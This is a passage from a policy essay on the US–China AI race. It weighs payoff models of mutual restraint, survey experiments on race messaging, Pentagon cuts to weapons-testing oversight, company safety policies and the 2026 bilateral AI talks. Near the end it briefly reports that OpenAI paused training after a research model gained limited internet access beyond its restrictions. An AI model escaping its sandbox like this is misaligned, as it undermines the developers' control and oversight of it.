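Neither model does much to show when rivals could agree to stop. Katzke and Futerman (2024) take up that question for superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, the hawks' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this same assumption makes a race terrible for everyone. A rival might attack to prevent that advantage, the developers might lose control of the system, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. States would then face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race.

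Some made-up payoffs show what is at stake. The figures are what one state receives:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability the state gives to its rival holding back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least p + 2, or when p is at least two thirds. A state that is 70% confident that its rival will hold back does the same, and one that is 60% confident races. A speech that lowers a state's confidence from 70% to 60% could therefore start a race that neither side wanted.

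If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p at every possible p. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice whatever a state believes about its rival. Race talk that works only by spreading suspicion can therefore change a state's choice in the first game but not in this one.

But race talk can also change the payoffs, or at least a government's view of them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The claim is about how much the winner gets, not what China intends, and a government that believed it might move from the first game to the second. Arguments about whether there is anything to win may therefore matter more than reassurance about China's intentions.

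Katzke and Futerman think restraint requires only modest trust, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Under the payoffs they print, a state would hold back whatever its rival did, which does not quite match their text. If the figures for racing alone and holding back alone are swapped, as the text implies, restraint makes sense whenever the chance that the rival holds back is at least one in nine. That low threshold depends on treating a state that holds back alone as only slightly worse off than if both raced. If superintelligence is decisive, such a state might lose everything. In the made-up game, lowering its payoff from 0 to −10 raises the threshold from two thirds to about 92%. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a race might also end in ruin, which makes racing less attractive, but then the result depends on which outcome a government fears more.

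Their example shows how close the decision can be. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it does not build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would build it. If that government put the chance of China building one at 5%, it would hold back. The decision depends on Washington's estimate of China's intentions, so exaggerating them could lead the United States to build a superintelligence when holding back would be safer.

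### Experiments and games

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment on such messages, an American survey reported in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them down to a sample of 2,000, according to the Centre's full report (2019). Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to a control group or to one of three short news articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official on investing heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk to warn that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

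Everyone then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average people weakly agreed with both, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the other messages had little effect. In particular, nationalist talk of staying ahead did not noticeably make people more hawkish.

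This is weak evidence against the claim that talking about a race creates one. Every respondent, including those in the control group, had first read that "an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore compares different messages about a race and cannot show what people would think if nobody had mentioned one. The 27% effect also looks fragile, because the Hawking article contained the same warning about war but did not produce a similar result.

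*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller test of whether imagining a crisis makes people expect less cooperation. Its 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk. About half first imagined being the American president on the day advisers report a Chinese breakthrough in AI. All 42 estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation. The tentative result is that imagining the crisis raised these estimates, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict. But with about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could produce this result.

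The public seems to overestimate China outside experiments too. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), people who thought China was more advanced in AI outnumbered those who chose the United States by three to one, though many were unsure. Only 43% thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead. So voters may think the United States is in a close race, or losing, and still not press the government hard to win.

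Simulation games come closer to the choices that leaders face. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 study by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, whose war game of a race to superintelligence regularly ended with the states that were behind entering direct military conflict. This is consistent with the view that states are dangerous when they fall behind. But the game assumes a race from the start, and its players do not suffer the consequences of a war they begin.

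Officials could be either more or less responsive to race talk than survey respondents and players. Their intelligence reports and expert staff should make a slogan less persuasive, but they also have budgets to defend, which may give them a reason to repeat one. Experiments can show whether a message persuades strangers who read it once, but not whether it changes the decision to test a weapon. Governments' past actions are better evidence of that.

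### The Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that says military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. It tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. The strategy does not define the word, and Hegseth may have used it more loosely.

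The strategy's instructions are more concrete. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also orders the removal of "blockers", in a list that includes test and evaluation. It is not entirely clear whether testing is a blocker or is itself being blocked, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is among the obstacles. The strategy was one of three memoranda of 9 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Three days later, Hegseth said of such obstacles in a speech at SpaceX, "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

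This is the most direct support for Scharre's 2019 warning, because a defence secretary cites a race as the reason to accept more risk. The strategy refers to adversaries and an "AI arms race" but never names China. It also has domestic targets, including slow contracting and AI models that Hegseth considers ideological, so foreign rivalry is unlikely to be the whole explanation. As a statement of policy, it does not show that anyone has skipped a particular test.

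There is firmer evidence that oversight of testing has shrunk. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals such as the failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, to oversee the armed services' testing. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put its staff at 94 before the order and 46 after. Authorised civilian posts fell further, from 126 to 30, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) that quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

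The letter's signatories oppose the cuts, but the figures come from GAO. Its auditors found that the remaining staff had more programmes to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields, and could not access a central store of test data for about two months. The auditors concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) notes that several factors contributed to the shorter list of programmes, so the loss of staff may not fully explain it.

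As with the V-22, the visible pressure behind these cuts was domestic, and rivalry with China is not the best explanation for them. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites redundant functions that get in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. Hegseth also presented it as saving $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025), and the department has acknowledged that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review behind it. The order came seven months before the AI strategy, so the strategy's race talk cannot have caused it. A belief in a race may still have made the order easier to defend, because it appealed to speed.

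The cuts affect all weapons, and the armed services still run their own tests. But AI may be more exposed than most technologies because it suits rapid prototyping. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the Pentagon's fast-track procurement route, and GAO reported concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid testing. Senator Warren's office also cites a December 2025 GAO report that recommended involving testers early to deliver weapons on time, so if GAO is right, cutting testers may not speed up delivery.

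The same administration asks for more assurance in other policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a national security memorandum by Trump requires contracts to specify that AI must be reliable, robust beyond expected conditions and steerable to the commander's intent. Under Biden, voluntary testing of the most advanced models went through a civilian standards body. A contractual requirement could be stricter, but it also moves the testing in-house, where the government needs enough independent people to check it.

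### The companies

AI companies have a more immediate reason to hurry than governments, because they can lose customers within weeks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview, asserts that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, others rush out their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. Companies' own policies are better evidence of how rivalry affects their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

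Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. In TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead. This resembles the reasoning in the trust dilemma, in which a player stops holding back because it doubts that the others will. Both companies referred to competing developers in general, so commercial rivalry explains these changes at least as well as rivalry with China. Companies more readily mention foreign rivals when they discuss public policy. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

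OpenAI's conduct later that year suggests that competition does not always override caution. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). On 20 September it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October with frontier training cut off from the live internet, according to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

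OpenAI paused while Anthropic and Google were competing for the same customers and Chinese developers were a few months behind. In the simplest race models, a team in that position would have carried on. But those models treat danger as a probability that a team accepts in advance, whereas OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong in its own systems and could have damaged the company whatever its rivals did. The pauses also lasted only about 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of the training, so they used up at most about a quarter of a three-month lead over China. They show that a company will stop briefly to fix a specific fault, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for long enough to fall behind its rivals.

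## US–China talks on military and advanced AI

Scharre's 2021 article lists steps rivals could take without much trust: joint declarations, codes of conduct, openness about testing, and unofficial talks between experts that might lead to official ones. He warns that nothing guarantees Chinese good faith. By late 2026 the United States and China had tried or promised most of these steps, while American leaders kept describing AI as a race.

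### Confidence-building and arms control

Most of Scharre's proposals are confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding measures that make rivals more transparent to each other and could lower the risk of accidental escalation. Arms control goes further by limiting weapons or their use, usually with a way to check compliance. For example, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not limit weapons, but their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of them and let inspectors confirm it.

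Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed specific measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). One, which draws on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave. Under that agreement, the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for manoeuvring near each other and arranged to meet every year. Horowitz and Scharre also want militaries to be more open about how they test AI, which they can do without revealing a weapon's capabilities. For nuclear weapons, they propose that states keep launch decisions under strict human control and give up uncrewed launch platforms.

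Rules for incidents would mainly help against Scharre's "flash war", since each side could better judge whether a strange manoeuvre was an attack. Openness about testing addresses the race to the bottom on safety because, as in the trust dilemma, a government that knows its rival is still testing has less reason to skip its own tests. But a government that had stopped testing could publish the same reassuring document.

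Scharre is more doubtful about arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), he and Megan Lamberth argue that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, though limits on particular uses may be possible. They say past agreements depended on how a weapon's military value compared with its perceived horror, and on practical matters such as whether states could check compliance. Autonomous weapons look unpromising on both counts because they are useful and compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors could count nuclear missiles, but the only difference between a drone that needs human approval to fire and one that does not may be its software, which its owner can change after inspectors leave.

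This argument is stronger against banning autonomous weapons than against limiting the most advanced models. Training those models takes large data centres, which are easier to detect than a change in a drone's code, and plans for a negotiated slowdown rely on that difference.

### From expert talks to the nuclear statement

Experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since 2019, before the two governments began official talks. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, which came out of this dialogue, distinguishes "governance regimes", meant to make AI-powered military crises less likely, from "preparedness regimes", meant to reduce the harm to civilians if a crisis happens anyway. In these unofficial talks, experts can try out ideas that officials are not ready to endorse. It is hard to show that the meetings caused any later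 agreement, but when the governments started talking, both had people who already knew the subject and each other.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed in San Francisco in 2023 to forming a working group on AI, but CNAS (2024), Scharre's own think tank, found the following April that the two governments had made little progress in defining it. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. By the two governments' own accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement.

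In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is almost exactly what Horowitz and Scharre had proposed, and it remains the clearest case of the two countries adopting one of Scharre's ideas. The agreement required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide. It also does not cover the software that informs the decision. In the 1983 false alarm, people controlled the missiles throughout, but the warning system created the danger.

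Official engagement on AI safety then lapsed for two years, according to a 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review.

### The Beijing and Washington summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after their summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported in July that the governments had announced few details. Chow links the renewed concern in both countries to Mythos, a model that Anthropic released in April and that showed unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Shared alarm may therefore have done more to restart the talks than any easing of the rivalry.

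The first session took place in New York in September during a round of trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had reached no formal agreement on AI. Late that night the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange due by November and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the title does not mean that the talks are only about machines that surpass people.

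The governments have not explained what would count as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) could not establish what would trigger the channel or what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

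OpenAI's September pause, which began the same weekend as the New York session, shows why the definition matters. China might reasonably want to hear about a model getting past its restrictions, but OpenAI could just as reasonably call it a fault that it had found and contained. The governments have published nothing that would settle the question.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scharre wants similar openness about testing, but he is concerned mainly with weapons, while Bessent was speaking of advanced models in general.

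Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more definite result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

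In the same interview, Bessent said both that this pledge covers "any military decisions" and, more narrowly, that no major operation should start without a human being involved. A warship that shoots down incoming missiles automatically would break the broad version but comply with the narrow one. The narrow version would also do little to prevent a flash war, because a person could approve an operation and then lose control of how fast it escalated. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

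Beijing may not regard this as a separate pledge. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), describes Xi calling for the two countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Chinese officials may think the general phrase covers the military, or Bessent may have made a loose exchange sound firmer than it was. The 2024 nuclear statement was clearer on this point because the two governments published matching wording.

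The US and Chinese accounts of the September summit also differ. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The disagreement over global rules matters more than the name. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

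| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Military AI at Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must stay under human control, with no separate military pledge |
| Global governance | Talks must not lead to it | The UN should be the main channel |

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for that month, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary on what the two countries should discuss next. By early December, neither government appeared to have reported a separate session. They may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met quietly. The governments have not published any testing practices or terms for the channel. Trump and Xi are due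 to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who takes part

The armed forces have no visible role in the talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the New York session under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report of the commerce ministry's briefing. Military officers may advise them, but there is no public record of it. This arrangement has some advantages, since the trade teams already meet regularly and private companies build the models most likely to cause an incident. But it also means that a treasury secretary is the main public source for a promise about how the two militaries will fight, and that a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about AI accidents.

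Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that applies lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way, since political anger would probably be greatest when the two sides most needed to talk.

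Experts disagree about where to begin. CNAS (2026) considers military AI the easiest subject to make progress on, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS) would start with misuse by non-state actors, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Tsinghua proposal is probably easier for both governments to accept, since it treats neither of them as the threat. For the same reason, it does less about the danger Scharre describes, in which each military cuts back on testing out of fear of the other.

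They also disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI and "modest constraints" on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that McGuire's plan would turn the dialogue into an arms control negotiation, and that even Triolo's is more than the next phase can deliver. The objection to McGuire's plan is persuasive. But the incident channel needs at least a small part of Triolo's plan, because officials can't send a useful alert until they know what to report.

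### What the talks mean for the dispute

Lonergan concludes that the dialogue and channel are not arms control. They have no means of verification or enforcement, and they would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. They are therefore limited evidence about the race framing, since two countries can keep a hotline open while racing as hard as before, as the Cold War rivals did.

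The talks refute the simplest form of the critics' argument, that race rhetoric rules out cooperation. Trump kept saying that whoever wins AI wins, but he still agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and, on Bessent's account, a pledge on military decisions. Most critics, however, claim only that the rhetoric makes governments hastier and cooperation harder. The talks are stronger evidence against the hawks who treat cooperation with Beijing as impossible and use this as a reason to race. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the dialogue needs mutual self-interest, not trust, and the record so far supports this.

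The limited results give the critics some support. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is more direct evidence than critics usually have, because a president cited the race itself as his reason for agreeing to less. His reluctance was not absolute, since two months later he endorsed minimum guardrails without defining them.

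Race rhetoric does not fully explain why the talks have achieved so little. The Geneva meeting under Biden, who spoke of AI in less triumphal terms, produced less than the New York session under Trump. If rhetoric were the main obstacle, Geneva should have produced more. The comparison is rough, because AI was far more capable in 2026 and both governments had more to fear from it. But it suggests that alarm about what the technology can do may matter more than how leaders talk about the contest. Verification would also be difficult whatever language leaders used.

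The talks did not slow the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories must keep their lead, and that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicts that the new controls will test the détente. Scharre's combination of chip controls and limited cooperation has therefore proved possible, at least while the cooperation requires very little. Nobody has yet tested whether it could survive a more demanding commitment, such as inspections.

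The case some Americans make for talks contains a similar tension. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. It also helps Americans understand China's vulnerabilities, she said, "much less how to exploit it". CNAS likewise argues that talking about military AI can signal strength towards China as well as help keep the peace. These arguments may win over hawks who would otherwise oppose any dialogue. But Chinese officials can read them too, and if they expect the United States to exploit what they disclose, they have good reason not to report an accident.
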